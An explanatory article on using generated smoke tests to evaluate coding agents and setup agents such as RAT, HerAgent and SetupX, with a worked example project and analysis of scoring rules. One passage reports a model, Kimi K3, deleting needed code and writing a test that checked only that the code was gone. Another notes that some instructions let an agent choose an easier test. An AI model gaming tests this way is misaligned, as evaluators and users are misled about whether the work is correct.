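# Automatically generated smoke tests as a substitute for test suites when evaluating coding agents

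## Why evaluators use smoke tests when a repository has no test suite

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository (the folder that holds a project's source code and its history) by running commands and editing files in a loop. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent has done it. Most coding benchmarks decide this by running tests. Many projects have a test suite, a set of small programs the developers wrote to check their code, which an evaluator can run after the agent finishes. Many others have none, so some evaluators generate smoke tests for them, which are quick checks that the software starts or runs without an error, and count a clean run as success.

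### How tests score an agent

*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual procedure of scoring agents with hidden tests. It puts old, deleted code back into 34 Python projects, so that tests which used to pass now fail, and asks agents to remove it. The agent works for up to 60 minutes in a container, an isolated system with its own installed software, and cannot see the tests. The evaluation program then applies the agent's edits to a fresh copy of the repository in a second container and runs the hidden tests there. A task counts as resolved only if every test file passes. The best of the seven models, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 23% of the tasks. A second score gives partial credit for the share of failing test files that the agent made pass, but drops to zero if the agent broke any test file that had passed before.

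A test runs some of the code and checks whether the result is right. Testers use the word "oracle" for whatever determines whether the result is right. For example, a test in Homebrew's *Formula Cookbook*, the manual for people who add software to the Homebrew package manager, runs a program that deletes the item B from a list, then checks that the program prints `mylist=A:C; export mylist`. The expected text is the oracle, and the test fails if the program prints anything else.

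The exit code, the number that a command returns to the operating system when it ends, is a much weaker oracle. Zero means that the command reports no error, but a program that calculates and prints the wrong answer still returns zero. The program that runs a test suite also returns an exit code, which is normally zero only if every comparison in the suite passed. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot or almost nothing from a zero, depending on what the command checked before it ended.

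One RepoClean task shows how a poor test oracle misleads. The model Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only whether the method was gone. That test passed, but a hidden test that called the method failed.

### Why environment setup comes first

Evaluators can't run any tests until the repository itself runs. That requires environment setup, which means installing the right version of the programming language, the project's libraries and often some system software, usually inside a container. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAT* that without a working environment nobody can verify even correct code. Training needs a working environment too. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *EnvPilot* that an agent in reinforcement learning earns its reward by running code, so in an unstable environment it would learn from setup errors.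 Setup has therefore become a separate task with its own agents and benchmarks.

In the task Huang and colleagues define, an agent must build an environment *e* for a repository *R*, along with a verification sequence π(*R*) of commands that show the environment works. The setup succeeds if π(*R*) finishes in *e* without error. When the repository has a test suite, π(*R*) can simply be the command that runs it. When it has none, someone has to choose the commands, and what counts as success depends on that choice.

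Setup evaluators also don't always require the tests in a suite to pass. Chen and colleagues use a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the setup from the record of the agent's work, mainly the output of the last command. The judge fails the setup if a library is missing, the code does not compile or the program crashes. It passes the setup if the test runner starts, works through the tests and prints its final summary, even if some tests fail. They reason that a wrong result may come from a bug that was already in the code, and the agent's job was only to make the code run.

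Under this rule, the suite serves as a large smoke test. It is useful because it runs a lot of code, and its comparisons no longer matter. An evaluator who replaces it with a generated smoke test loses coverage, possibly most of it, but does not lose an oracle that was in use. When the agent has written or changed code, however, as in RepoClean, the comparisons are the reason for running the suite.

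### Two meanings of "smoke test"

The term "smoke test" predates software and is usually traced to electronics, where an engineer switches on a newly built circuit and looks for smoke before measuring anything else. Programmers adopted it for a quick first check that catches major failures, and researchers studying coding agents now use it for two rather different things.

The term "smoke test" has two meanings. It can mean a shallow check that imports a module, starts the program, runs a command from the documentation and looks for errors. It can also mean a quick sample of an existing test suite, which is how Yuan and colleagues use it when preparing RepoClean. An agent writes the recipe for a container, and a validation tool builds it, picks up to ten of the project's test files at random and runs them. If at least half pass, the tool returns the status `smoke_passed`. The system then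 runs every test file in its own new container and keeps the passing ones as the benchmark's fixed test set. Sampling first saves time because the full run may take up to two hours, and ten files are usually enough to reveal a badly broken container.

Those ten files contain the developers' comparisons, so passing them gives some evidence about the code's behaviour. Selecting them also requires an existing test suite to sample from. Below, "smoke test" means the shallow check.

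### How many repositories have no tests

The share of repositories with tests varies widely between groups. Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, searched several groups of 335 GitHub repositories for test files. Among the repositories with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), 94.6% had at least one test file, compared with only 57.0% in a control group of ordinary projects.

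The researchers chose that control group to resemble the projects they were mainly studying, which their creators describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from prompts with little human review. The group is therefore not a random sample of GitHub and leans towards young, little-known projects; the median vibe-coded project in the study has nine stars. The count also relies on file and folder names, so it misses tests inside source files, where Rust projects often put them. The true share of projects without tests is therefore probably somewhat lower than 43%.

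*A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) reported a much lower share, with test files in 17.17% of 82,447 open-source projects. Nearly half of those projects were very small, and 67.2% of the large ones had test files. The two studies' samples differ too much to show a trend, but in both, larger or more popular projects were more likely to have tests, so a benchmark that requires tests would tend to favor those projects.

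Coding agents may be making repositories without tests less common. The share of vibe-coded projects with tests rose from 18.2% among those created in February and March 2025 to 72.2% among those created in October and November 2026. Hora and colleagues suggest that agents now often write tests as a by-product of their work. They did not examine the quality of these tests, and a suite that an agent wrote and nobody read may not give an evaluator much more information than a smoke test would.

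### What an evaluator can do about it

Most benchmark builders leave out repositories that have no test suite, which is the simplest option. Yuan and colleagues started with Python projects that had more than 5,000 stars and a test suite, then used an agent to drop those that had only a few scattered test files or relied mainly on manual testing. Chen and colleagues required at least 1,000 stars and executable tests for AES-Bench, their set of 112 setup tasks. The projects they selected average roughly 11,000 to 57,000 stars, depending on the language.

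Scores on such a set describe software maintained by a large community, so it is safer to assume that they do not carry over to ordinary repositories. They could be too high, because well-kept projects tend to have better instructions. They could also be too low, because Chen and colleagues argue that mature projects with broad suites are harder to set up: the agent must respect exact tool versions, run project-specific scripts and install system packages. Excluding repositories without tests also changes the mix of languages. Among the vibe-coded projects, 68.9% of those in Rust had test files, compared with 40.0% of those in JavaScript, so a filter for tests would remove JavaScript projects at about twice the rate.

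The second option is to count the repository as a failure. EnvPilot's judge does this, failing any setup in which the agent installs every library but runs no tests. The rule does no harm within AES-Bench, because every repository there has tests to run, and it stops an agent from passing with an untested installation. On a broader collection, it would badly distort the scores. On one like Hora and colleagues' control group, a perfect agent would score about 57%, losing the other 43 points because the projects' developers hadn't written tests.

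Evaluators can also settle for a successful build. Huang and colleagues do this for Java, Rust and JavaScript or TypeScript, counting the setup as successful if the build command ends without error. The strength of this evidence depends on the language. Building a Rust project compiles all of it and links it to its libraries, which is fairly strong evidence that the environment is complete. For JavaScript, the command is `npm install` or `yarn install`, which fetches the project's libraries and need not run any of the project's own code. A build rule will therefore tend to overstate success by different amounts in different languages, so differences in success rates between languages will partly reflect differences between the build commands.

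The remaining choice is to keep the repository and supply the missing π(*R*). For projects with neither tests nor setup scripts, Huang and colleagues look for an entry point, the file or command by which a user starts the program, or generate smoke tests. This is the only one of the four options that both admits ordinary projects and tries to run them. Its cost is error in the measurement, and a little arithmetic shows where that error falls. Suppose that a share *s* of an agent's setups truly work, that all of these pass the smoke test, and that the test also passes a share *f* of the broken ones (its false pass rate). The benchmark then reports

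*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

If a smoke test has a false pass rate of 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, an agent that truly succeeds on 90% of repositories scores 92%, while one that succeeds on 30% scores 44%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. A loose test thus helps weak agents most and makes all agents look more alike, even if its false pass rate is the same for every agent.

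Generated tests can also fail a correct setup, because a command copied from the documentation may need a password, a network connection or a graphics card that the container lacks. And when a benchmark mixes repositories that have test suites with repositories that don't, it may count a single command that printed a help page as the same success as several hundred completed tests.

### What software packagers do

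Packagers faced the problem of missing test suites long before coding agents existed. A packager takes a project that somebody else wrote and prepares it so that users of an operating system can install it with one command. The large collections hold many thousands of packages, and their maintainers need some sign that an installed package works, whether or not the project has tests.

Under the *Python Packaging Guidelines* of Fedora, a Linux distribution, packagers should run a project's test suite, if it has one, each time they build the package. If they cannot do so with reasonable effort, they must at least run a basic smoke test, such as importing the packaged module. Common obstacles are tests that need network access, special hardware or libraries that Fedora does not package. Packagers may skip particular failing tests, but they may not disable the whole suite to make a build succeed.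 The reason given in the guidelines is that most Python errors appear only when the code runs, which applies equally to code written by agents.

An import check is about as small as a test can be. Hrončok demonstrates one on the package `six` in *Introduce %py3_check_import*. The build system runs `import six` in Python, and if the module loads, the command returns zero and the build continues. When the packager adds a nonexistent module to the check, Python reports an error, the command returns a nonzero exit code, and the build stops. Asked on Fedora's mailing list in June 2021 why the rules for Python should be stricter than those for other software, Hrončok answered that packagers "regularly got bitten by pure Python packages without tests". The check evidently catches real mistakes, such as missing files or libraries, which also break many environment setups.

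Debian, another Linux distribution, accepts similar tests but gives them less weight. According to *Autopkgtest*, the documentation for Debian's system for testing installed packages, a test normally passes if it returns zero and prints nothing to standard error. Packagers can label a test "superficial" if it covers little of the software, such as one that compiles and runs a "hello world" program against a C library without using any of the library's functions, or one that only imports a Python module. Debian treats a superficial test's failure like any other, but counts a pass as only a weak sign of success.

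Some of these tests are generated automatically, much like the smoke tests now used to evaluate agents. For families of similar packages, such as Perl or Ruby libraries, a tool called autodep8 writes the test description when the packager has not supplied one. In the Debian mailing-list thread *Is there any information about failed autopkgtest in UDD?* (2020), a developer explained that most of these automatic tests are superficial, so passing one gives little confidence that the package works as intended, although failing one is very bad news.

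The label affects how long a new version of a package must wait in Debian's "unstable" collection before it moves on. Good test results shorten the wait. According to a report on Launchpad, the bug tracker of the related system Ubuntu, a typical package with passing tests waits two days instead of five, but a package with only superficial tests gets no reduction because Debian records their passes as neutral. Debian's automatic checker, Lintian, also gives these packages a tag with a request for more meaningful tests. Debian's wiki warns packagers against a suite that consists only of `/bin/true`, a command that does nothing and always returns zero. Such a suite is an extreme example of a trivially passing test, one that passes whatever state the software is in.

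Benchmarks that count a passed smoke test as one full success, equal to a completed suite, give it more weight than Debian does, and with less justification. A packager usually starts from software that already works for its developers, so most packages that pass a weak test are probably fine. An agent's setups fail much more often. On AES-Bench, one in four failed even for EnvPilot, the best system in the comparison. With more failed setups, a weak test has more chances to pass a broken one.

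Homebrew's maintainers recommend tests that need no user input and try the program's basic function, such as running `foo build-foo input.foo` to process a small file. They consider `foo --version` and `foo --help` bad tests, though they concede that such tests are widespread. Many programs can print a version number without loading most of their code. For a library, Homebrew suggests compiling and running a few lines that use it, perhaps taken from the project's documentation. For software that requires a password, the test can try to connect with a wrong one and confirm that the program refuses in the expected way. This gives the tester an oracle even without full use of the program.

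The same manual adds that "a bad test is better than no test at all". This is surely right for a packager, because the package will be released either way and the bad test may catch a crash. It is more doubtful for an evaluator, who can leave the repository out. A version command that nearly always succeeds would raise every agent's score without measuring any agent's ability.

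## How smoke tests are generated from a repository

To use a repository that has no tests, an evaluator has to get the verification commands π(*R*) from its documentation, configuration files or code. An invented project called tempconv illustrates what each of these yields.

### The example: tempconv

tempconv is a command-line tool, meaning that people run it by typing its name in a terminal. It reads a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) of Celsius temperatures and prints the table with a Fahrenheit column added. Its repository has no tests and only six files:

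```
README.md              says: run "pip install ." and then "tempconv sample.csv"
pyproject.toml         defines the command tempconv; lists no libraries
requirements.txt       lists pandas
sample.csv             a short table of temperatures
tempconv/__init__.py   empty
tempconv/cli.py        the program
```

The program itself is short:

```python
import argparse

def convert(path):
    import pandas as pd
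    table = pd.read_csv(path)
    table["fahrenheit"] = table["celsius"] * 9 / 5 + 32
    print(table.to_csv(index=False))

def main():
    parser = argparse.ArgumentParser(prog="tempconv")
    parser.add_argument("csv_file")
    args = parser.parse_args()
    convert(args.csv_file)
```

pandas is a popular library for working with tables. Most Python programs import their libraries at the top of the file, but here the import sits inside `convert`, so Python looks for pandas only when somebody converts a file. Programmers often do this with large libraries to make a program start faster.

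These files suggest four smoke tests, each of which passes if its command returns zero.

| Test | Command | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | `test -f pyproject.toml && test -d tempconv` | The expected files exist |
| T2 | `python -c "import tempconv"` | Python finds the package and loads `__init__.py`, which is empty |
| T3 | `tempconv --help` | The command is installed, and `cli.py` loads and prints its help page |
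| T4 | `tempconv sample.csv` | The command is installed, pandas loads, and the conversion runs to its end |

An evaluator would run all four from the repository's root folder. This matters for T2 because `python -c` looks for packages in the current folder first, and the root folder contains the `tempconv` package folder.

Someone who follows the README exactly runs `pip install .`, which installs the `tempconv` command but not pandas, because only `requirements.txt` mentions pandas. Without pandas, T1, T2 and T3 pass, but T4 fails with the error `No module named 'pandas'`, so the program can't perform its only function.

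### The order in which RAT looks for a test

RAT, the setup agent that Huang and colleagues presented in April 2026, has a tool for this job named `construct_test`. The tool works through a repository in order:

1. It checks the directory structure.
2. It extracts run commands from the documentation.
3. It looks for entry points.
4. If these steps give it nothing to run, it falls back on version checks, structure checks and imports of the core modules.

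It then returns the entry point, the run commands and whatever test files it found, and a companion tool, `run_test`, executes them.

On tempconv, the directory check would find a Python package and no tests. The README would supply `tempconv sample.csv`, which is T4, and `pyproject.toml` would supply the command's name, which is enough to write T3. If the documentation and entry points supplied nothing, T1 and T2 would remain. A version check would not work here because tempconv has no `--version` option, so `tempconv --version` fails with exit code 2 even in a perfect environment. `python --version` would succeed, but it runs none of the project's code.

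The procedure looks for a documented command before it falls back on an import, so the strength of the test depends on how well the developers documented their project. If tempconv had no README, the strongest test left would be T3. If the definition of the command were also missing, only T1 and T2 would be left, and both pass without pandas. Poor documentation makes a repository harder to set up, which lowers an agent's score, but it also leads to an easier test, which raises the score. Readers can't see this in a success rate averaged over many repositories unless the evaluator also reports how many repositories received each kind of test.

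A weak test can lead to a worse environment as well as fail to detect one, because the agent uses the test to decide when to stop. RAT's standard instructions tell the model to find the entry point and create a usable test case early on, install what the repository needs, and call `stop` once the tests pass. If the test is T3, the agent stops with the setup half finished and never sees the error about pandas. T4 produces that error, which names the missing library, and one more command fixes it.

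Huang and colleagues use different instructions when the container comes from the repository's own Dockerfile, the recipe Docker uses to build it. The model must then create test cases, run them and "ensure they pass". It can do this by repairing the environment, but the wording also allows it to choose an easier test.

When comparing agents, it is safer to generate the tests once, from an untouched copy of the repository, and run the same ones on every agent's result. Otherwise an agent that picked T3 would beat an agent that picked T4 and failed it, even if the two had built identical environments. Huang and colleagues state that they used the same verification procedure for every method in their comparison.

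### Taking commands from the documentation

Developers write a README for people, who can tell a command from its output and know which parts to replace with their own values. A program that extracts commands has to make the same distinctions. One example in the README of *Envyr*, a tool that fetches a repository and runs it in a sandbox, begins with a dollar sign, which stands for the terminal prompt and is not part of the command. The next lines are progress messages from the program it runs, an internet speed test. An extractor that treated every line as a command would try to execute these messages.

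RAT would itself be awkward to test this way. Huang, Hua and colleagues' code repository, *RunAnyThing* (2026), has a detailed README with more than a dozen commands. Some only fetch or install things. The basic command-line call needs a language model, which for most users means a paid account and a secret key. Several versions of it also contain the placeholder `owner/repo`, which the reader has to replace with a real project's name. The other run commands start web servers, which keep running until someone stops them. An evaluator with no key would probably end up with the command-line program's help page, the equivalent of T3, even though the project's documentation is better than most.

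Some repositories have a cleaner source of commands, the configuration files for continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and checks a project after every change. A machine runs the commands in these files exactly as written, so they contain no prompts, sample output or placeholders. RAT includes a tool that converts the configuration files of GitHub's CI service into commands for a local container. Huang and colleagues report that this helped with Flask-MQTT, a library that connects web applications to a message broker (a program that passes messages between programs). The CI files showed that the project needs the Mosquitto broker running alongside it. An earlier setup agent, Repo2Run, missed this and kept changing the list of Python libraries, which could not have solved the problem. The drawback for evaluators is that CI mostly runs test suites, so a repository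 without tests may have no CI files, or only a build command in them.

Whether a documented command passes can also depend more on the container than on the agent's work. *Runabilly*, a tool that sets up each project in its own container, gives these containers full outbound internet access. Huang and colleagues restrict network access in theirs and name this restriction as one cause of the connection errors common among the Python projects on which RAT fails. The other causes are missing credentials and local services that nobody started. A test that downloads a data file could therefore pass under one policy and fail under the other with the same software installed.

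### Finding the entry point

When the documentation contains no usable command, the next place to look is the project's declaration of how it starts. Python projects have three common ways to declare this.

The clearest is a console script, a line in `pyproject.toml` that links a command name to a function. tempconv's would read:

```toml
[project.scripts]
tempconv = "tempconv.cli:main"
```

When pip installs the project, it creates a small program named `tempconv` that imports `tempconv/cli.py`, calls `main` and uses its return value as the exit code. If `main` returns nothing, the exit code is zero, so a smoke test can pass even when the program has failed. For example, if tempconv's author had wrapped the conversion in code that catches every error, prints "could not convert file" and carries on, `main` would return nothing and T4 would pass without pandas.

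A package can also contain a `__main__.py` file, which Python executes when the user types `python -m` and the package's name. *RUNE*, a Python package of benchmarks for AI models, labels this file as the package entry point, run with `python -m rune`. Its file listing also gives a second entry point, `python -m rune.api`, which starts a server. A test generator that stops at the first entry point it finds would leave the server untested.

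The third sign is the main guard, the line `if __name__ == "__main__":`. Code under this line runs when a user executes the file directly, but not when another file imports it. A text search finds main guards easily but usually returns too many, because developers also put them in examples, maintenance scripts and one-off experiments. Envyr detects Python entry points by looking for a main guard or a shebang (a first line starting with `#!` that names the program to run the file with). It breaks ties with a priority order, and the user can override its choice. An evaluator with thousands of repositories can't review each choice by hand, so some generated tests will run a script that has little to do with the main program.

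The kind of entry point also affects what the test covers. T3 calls the installed command, so it fails with "command not found" if the agent never installed tempconv. Running a file directly, as in `python tempconv/cli.py`, doesn't require installation. It would also test almost none of tempconv's code, because the file has no main guard and never calls `main` itself. Python would define two functions and exit with status zero.

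In JavaScript projects, a generator can find most of the commands it needs in `package.json`. The file's `bin` field links command names to files, much as a console script does. Its `scripts` field gives names to longer commands, so that `npm start` runs whatever the developer stored under `start`, which for a website is typically a server. These names can be misleading. For many years, `npm init`, the command that creates a new `package.json`, filled in a `test` script that only prints "no test specified" and returns an error. A generator that ran this placeholder as a test would fail the environment whether or not it worked.

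### Programs that never exit

T4 ends by itself, and its exit code determines whether it passes. A web server is supposed to run until someone stops it, so a test that waits for its exit code could wait forever. The simplest solution is to set a time limit of, say, 20 seconds. If the server crashes within that time, the test fails. If it is still running at the end, the evaluator stops it and counts a pass. Huang and colleagues write that RAT validates entry-point scripts through "strategic timeouts".

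Running out of time means opposite things for a server and for a tool that should finish. If `tempconv sample.csv` were still running after 20 seconds, something would be badly wrong. On Linux, a command run under the `timeout` utility returns 124 when the time runs out. The evaluation program has to count this as a pass for a server and a failure for a tool that should finish, so it must distinguish between them. With RUNE, running out of time would be a good sign for `python -m rune.api` and a suspicious one for `python -m rune`.

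Even for a real server, still running at the time limit is weak evidence that the program works. A server that can't reach its database may keep retrying for several minutes, and a program that has stopped to ask for a password will also still be running. A longer limit catches more slow crashes, but it doesn't catch a program that waits indefinitely, and it makes tests take longer. A better check is to send the server a request and see whether it answers. This takes more work, since the evaluator has to find out which port (the numbered address on which a server accepts connections) the server uses and which request it should accept. Some developers instead give the server a built-in limit of a few seconds, after which it shuts itself down and returns an exit code. Reaching the outer time limit can then count as a failure for every program, including servers.

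Time limits for ordinary commands also affect results. Huang and colleagues' experiments allow 600 seconds per command and 7,200 seconds for a whole session of at most 30 steps. The public version of RAT defaults to 300 seconds per command and 25 steps. A large project that takes seven minutes to compile would pass under the experiments' settings but fail under the defaults.

### What RAT ran on a real repository

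Huang and colleagues list every command from one session, in which RAT set up ALEAPP, a program that investigators use to extract activity records from Android phone data. They give the duration of each of the 27 steps, but not its output or exit code.

RAT first listed the files and read the README and `requirements.txt`. It then called `construct_test`, which took 23 seconds, by far the longest of the 27 steps and over a fifth of the total time. Next it installed the libraries and ran `python aleapp.py --help`. It then switched from the installed version of Python to 3.10, reinstalled everything and repeated the `--help` command. It called pytest, the usual program for running Python tests, to collect and run the project's tests, and then searched for files with "test" or "spec" in their names. Finally, it ran `python aleapp.py -p`, checked that Python could import tkinter (the library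 for drawing windows and buttons), imported ALEAPP's graphical interface module, and stopped.

Changing folders should take no time, but it took 1.7 seconds on each of five occasions, so that is roughly the overhead of any step. The first `--help` took only 0.1 seconds more than the overhead, and the second took 0.8 seconds more. This is consistent with the program crashing almost immediately under the original Python version and loading its libraries properly under 3.10. Huang and colleagues also say that RAT changed the version to resolve a compatibility problem. Running the tests took 1.5 seconds, less than changing folders, so pytest almost certainly found none to run. That would explain why the agent then searched for test files by name and returned to the entry point.

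If this reading is right, the session is a good argument for smoke tests. A command as shallow as `--help` exposed a wrong Python version, which an evaluator who only checked that the libraries had installed would have missed. But all of the checks are close to T2 and T3. ALEAPP is meant to read phone data, and none of the 27 commands gives it any. If a library that the program loads only when it parses one kind of record had been missing, as pandas was in tempconv, the session would have looked the same.

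The list also includes pytest and `openai`, a library for calling language models. RAT installed both before ALEAPP's own libraries and again after changing the Python version, presumably because its own tools need them. Installing `openai` also installs several other libraries, including tqdm, which displays progress bars, and pydantic, which checks data. Many Python projects use these too. If a project needs tqdm and the agent doesn't install it, a smoke test in this container will still pass, but the same setup will fail on a machine without the agent's tools. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the tools in a separate Python installation or by rebuilding the container without them before testing.

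### Mining commands with a language model

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, leave more of the work to a language model but restrict what it may propose. They began by going through 659 projects in Java and related languages and 324 in Python by hand, looking at the commands that these projects use. They sorted the commands into three levels, according to how much each proves about the environment:

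- **Installability:** the libraries install or the project builds, as with `pip install -r requirements.txt`.
- **Testability:** the environment can run unit tests, smoke tests or simple probes such as a version check.
- **Runnability:** the main program starts, or an integration test (a test of several parts working together) succeeds. `python main.py` is their standard example.

The setup agent, HerAgent, collects commands for all three levels before it starts testing the environment. It searches the repository for files likely to contain commands. According to the README of EuniAI's *HerAgent*, the public version of the code, these include CI configurations, pytest settings and build files. HerAgent gives the model the text of each file and instructs it to list every runnable command without generating new ones. HerAgent then discards empty lines, comments and obvious placeholders, and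 the model assigns each remaining command to a level and gives a reason. If a level is still empty, the agent searches again until every level has at least one command or it has used up its search rounds.

The ban on new commands guards against language models' tendency to invent commands that look right for a project but don't exist in it. A model that has seen thousands of command-line tools might well propose `tempconv --input sample.csv --output result.csv`. This command would fail even in a perfect environment, and the evaluator would wrongly blame the agent's setup.

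The last step relaxes the ban. HerAgent removes duplicates, keeping each command only at its most suitable level, and then adds common commands that seem to be missing. When the model is unsure, it searches the web with two fixed questions: whether the command is appropriate for its level, and "What common commands are missing?" Li and colleagues describe these additions as conservative. For a repository without tests, though, they may be the only commands at the Testability level, and common commands are not always suitable. On tempconv, `pytest`, the most common test command in Python, would return 5, its code for finding no tests, whatever the state of the environment, so `tempconv --help` would be a much better addition.

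The resulting lists are short. In the three benchmarks where Li and colleagues counted the commands, the median project has roughly two to four commands per level, though a few projects have far more.

Some documented commands need a file that the repository doesn't contain. While setting up the media player mpv, HerAgent wrote the missing scripts and created test media. Creating missing files makes a test like T4 possible for many more projects. But the agent then also chooses the input, and an input made up to get a command to succeed may use only a small part of the program.

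Li and colleagues ran the model at temperature 1, a setting that leaves some randomness in its answers, so two runs on the same repository may produce different lists. Huang and colleagues used temperature 0, which removes most of this variation. HerAgent saves the extracted commands to a file, so an evaluator could generate that file once, check a sample by hand and use it for every agent.

### How many commands have to pass

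A list of commands still needs a rule that turns several results into a verdict. Li and colleagues set exec(*c*) = 1 if the command *c* returns zero, and exec(*c*) = 0 otherwise. If *C* is the set of commands at one level, then

exec(*C*) = 1 ⟺ exec(*c*) = 1 for at least one *c* ∈ *C*.

One successful command is thus enough to reach a level, and the environment's final grade is the highest level at which any command succeeded.

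Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SETUPX*, use nearly the opposite rule. For a repository *R*, they take the set *F* of everything that the repository declares it can run, such as its test suite and its documented commands. With *D* as the set of container images that can be reproduced and *B* as the set of failures that the setup caused, an environment *E* is valid under this condition:

Valid(*E*, *R*) ⟺ *E* ∈ *D*, and Run(*f*, *E*) ∉ *B* for every *f* ∈ *F*.

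The set *B* covers incompatible libraries, missing build tools, invalid or incomplete installations, and mismatches in the verification strategy. It excludes failures caused by the project itself, such as bugs in its code, faulty tests or unsupported features. An environment can therefore still be valid when a command fails, as long as the setup did not cause the failure.

These rules can give opposite verdicts on the half-finished tempconv setup. Under SetupX's rule, the environment is invalid because the README declares `tempconv sample.csv`, which fails because pandas is missing. Under HerAgent's rule, the verdict depends on how the model classifies `tempconv --help`. If it counts the command as a simple probe, the environment reaches Testability but not Runnability, because the only command at the Runnability level fails. But Li and colleagues also list commands that start a command-line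 interface under Runnability, and `--help` arguably is one. If the model classifies it that way, its success puts the environment at the top level, even though the program can't convert temperatures.

RATBench, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues built along with RAT, uses a share instead of a yes or no. For Python repositories with neither tests nor setup scripts, it treats the entry points and smoke tests as the verified tests and reports

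success rate = (tests passed) / (verified tests).

The half-finished setup would score 75% if the verified tests were T1 to T4, 50% if they were T3 and T4, and zero if T4 were the only one. The environment is the same in all three cases, so under this rule an evaluator can raise a score just by adding easy tests.

As commands are added, one of the other two rules, HerAgent's, becomes easier to satisfy and the second becomes harder. Suppose that a level has four commands, and that in a broken environment each has a 20% chance of passing anyway, independently of the others. HerAgent's rule, which needs only one command to pass, would accept 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of broken environments. A rule that required all four to pass would accept only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Suppose also that in a working environment each command has a 10% chance of failing for an unrelated reason, such as a missing password. HerAgent's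 rule would accept almost every working environment, but a rule that simply required all four commands to return zero would reject 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Commands from the same repository tend to pass or fail together because they share libraries, so the real differences would be smaller, but in the same direction.

SetupX's rule avoids most of those wrong rejections by disregarding failures that the setup did not cause. Applying it requires finding the cause of each failure, which is easy when the message reads `No module named 'pandas'` and much harder when a program stops because it received an empty reply from somewhere. An exit code doesn't identify the cause, so Zhou and colleagues use two further agents to look for failures and judge them. These agents launch only a representative selection of the entry points in the README, so in practice the rule's "every" covers only the entry points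 they tried.

For many of the repositories that smoke tests are meant for, *F* may be close to empty. A project with no tests or documented commands declares nothing that could fail, so SetupX's formula, read literally, accepts any reproducible container, even one with nothing installed. Under HerAgent's rule, by contrast, the environment can never reach a level that has no commands, because reaching it requires a successful command. Zhou and colleagues partly cover this case by also checking that the project's core libraries can be imported, which requires no test suite. The gap hardly affects their benchmark of 100 repositories, since they kept only projects with detectable tests. An evaluator who applies the formula to projects without tests would have to add a minimum requirement to *F*, for example that the program's entry point must start.

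## The RATBench results and the experiment of removing tests

RATBench, RAT's companion benchmark, uses generated smoke tests for scoring. RAT scores highest on the repositories where these tests are used, but it is hard to tell from the published figures how much of this reflects RAT's ability rather than lenient tests. Some of the figures are also inconsistent with each other.

### The repositories

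Huang and colleagues collected more than 2,500 GitHub repositories and give statistics for a core set of 2,500, with 500 each for Python, Java, Rust, Go, and JavaScript or TypeScript. A repository needed at least 10 stars and some activity within the past year. AES-Bench requires at least 1,000 stars and RepoClean 5,000, so RATBench admits far more obscure projects. Its median Python project has 333 stars.

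RATBench samples GitHub projects by both size and popularity, because a random sample would consist mostly of small projects that are easy to set up. RAT's pass rate is 65.4% on small projects and 62.4% on medium ones, but only 4.8% on large ones. Popularity matters much less. The pass rate is 69.2% for projects with up to 100 stars and 59.4% for those with more than 1,000. Even after this sampling, large projects make up only 10.4% of the Python set and 4.2% of the JavaScript and TypeScript set.

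According to *RAT-bench*, the dataset's public description, every repository must contain a Dockerfile and unit tests. The description covers 2,000 repositories in four languages, because Go was added later, and it lists the same numbers of small, medium and large Python projects as the paper. So the 500 Python projects in the core set should all have test suites, and the repositories that need smoke tests must come from somewhere else. The description also lists three more Python sets, l1 to l3, which probably correspond to the three scenarios described below. Each is listed with zero repositories, so anyone who downloads this version of the dataset can't inspect the projects that lack tests.

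### How the score works

Huang and colleagues call RATBench's Python score, the share of verified tests that pass, the environment setup success rate, or ESSR.

A repository can get any score from 0% to 100%, but in most repositories RAT passes either all of the tests or none. An average ESSR of 63% therefore means roughly that 63% of the environments work.

Which tests count as verified depends on what the repository contains. Huang and colleagues distinguish three scenarios and report results for RAT and Repo2Run, both using the model DeepSeek-V3:

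| Scenario | The repository has | Verified tests | RAT | Repo2Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Tests and working container files | All existing tests | 50.5% | 39.8% |
| S2 | Tests only | Existing tests, minus those that fail because of bugs in the code | 69.5% | 25.4% |
| S3 | Neither | Entry points or generated smoke tests | 92.0% | 3.0% |

For S2, but not S1, Huang and colleagues leave out any test that fails even in an environment they have verified by hand. If bugs make ten of a project's 100 tests fail everywhere, a perfect environment scores 90% under the S1 rule and 100% under the S2 rule. This could account for part of RAT's rise from S1 to S2, but Repo2Run's score drops from S1 to S2, so something else must differ as well.

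Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, found another problem with the denominator when they reused part of RATBench to evaluate their own setup agent. RATBench does not give the number of tests that a working environment should find in each repository. Pytest collects tests by importing the test files before it runs them, and a missing library can make some of those imports fail. If a project has 200 tests and pytest collects only 50, all of which pass, the environment scores 100% on the tests it found but 25% on the full suite. Pan and colleagues therefore set a reference count for each of their 200 repositories. They had a strong coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 5) attempt each setup three times, checked that it had not modified the repository, and used the largest number of tests that pytest could collect repeatedly.

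Nobody can fix the count this way for S3, because the S3 repositories have no test suite to collect. The denominator is instead the number of tests the generator produced, and a generator that finds less to run usually produces an easier test.

### Build success in the other languages

The smoke tests apply only to Python. In the other languages, where a successful build is enough, RAT scores 98.7% on Rust, 71.7% on Go, 68.7% on JavaScript and TypeScript, and 41.3% on Java.

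Huang and colleagues accept that a program can build successfully and still fail to run, for example because an environment variable is unset. They use a successful build as their check because these languages have predictable build commands but often lack a standard way to start a program or run its tests. A build also catches many common setup errors, including incompatible library versions and missing symbols (names that the code uses but the compiler or linker can't find). They suggest adding automatic entry-point checks in the future.

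This is a fair reason for not starting the programs, since a Java project may be a library, a web server or a phone app, but a weaker one for not running the tests. Rust and Go each have a standard test command, `cargo test` and `go test`, and RAT's code repository, *RunAnyThing*, lists a test runner for each of the five languages. According to its description, the dataset also includes only repositories with unit tests.

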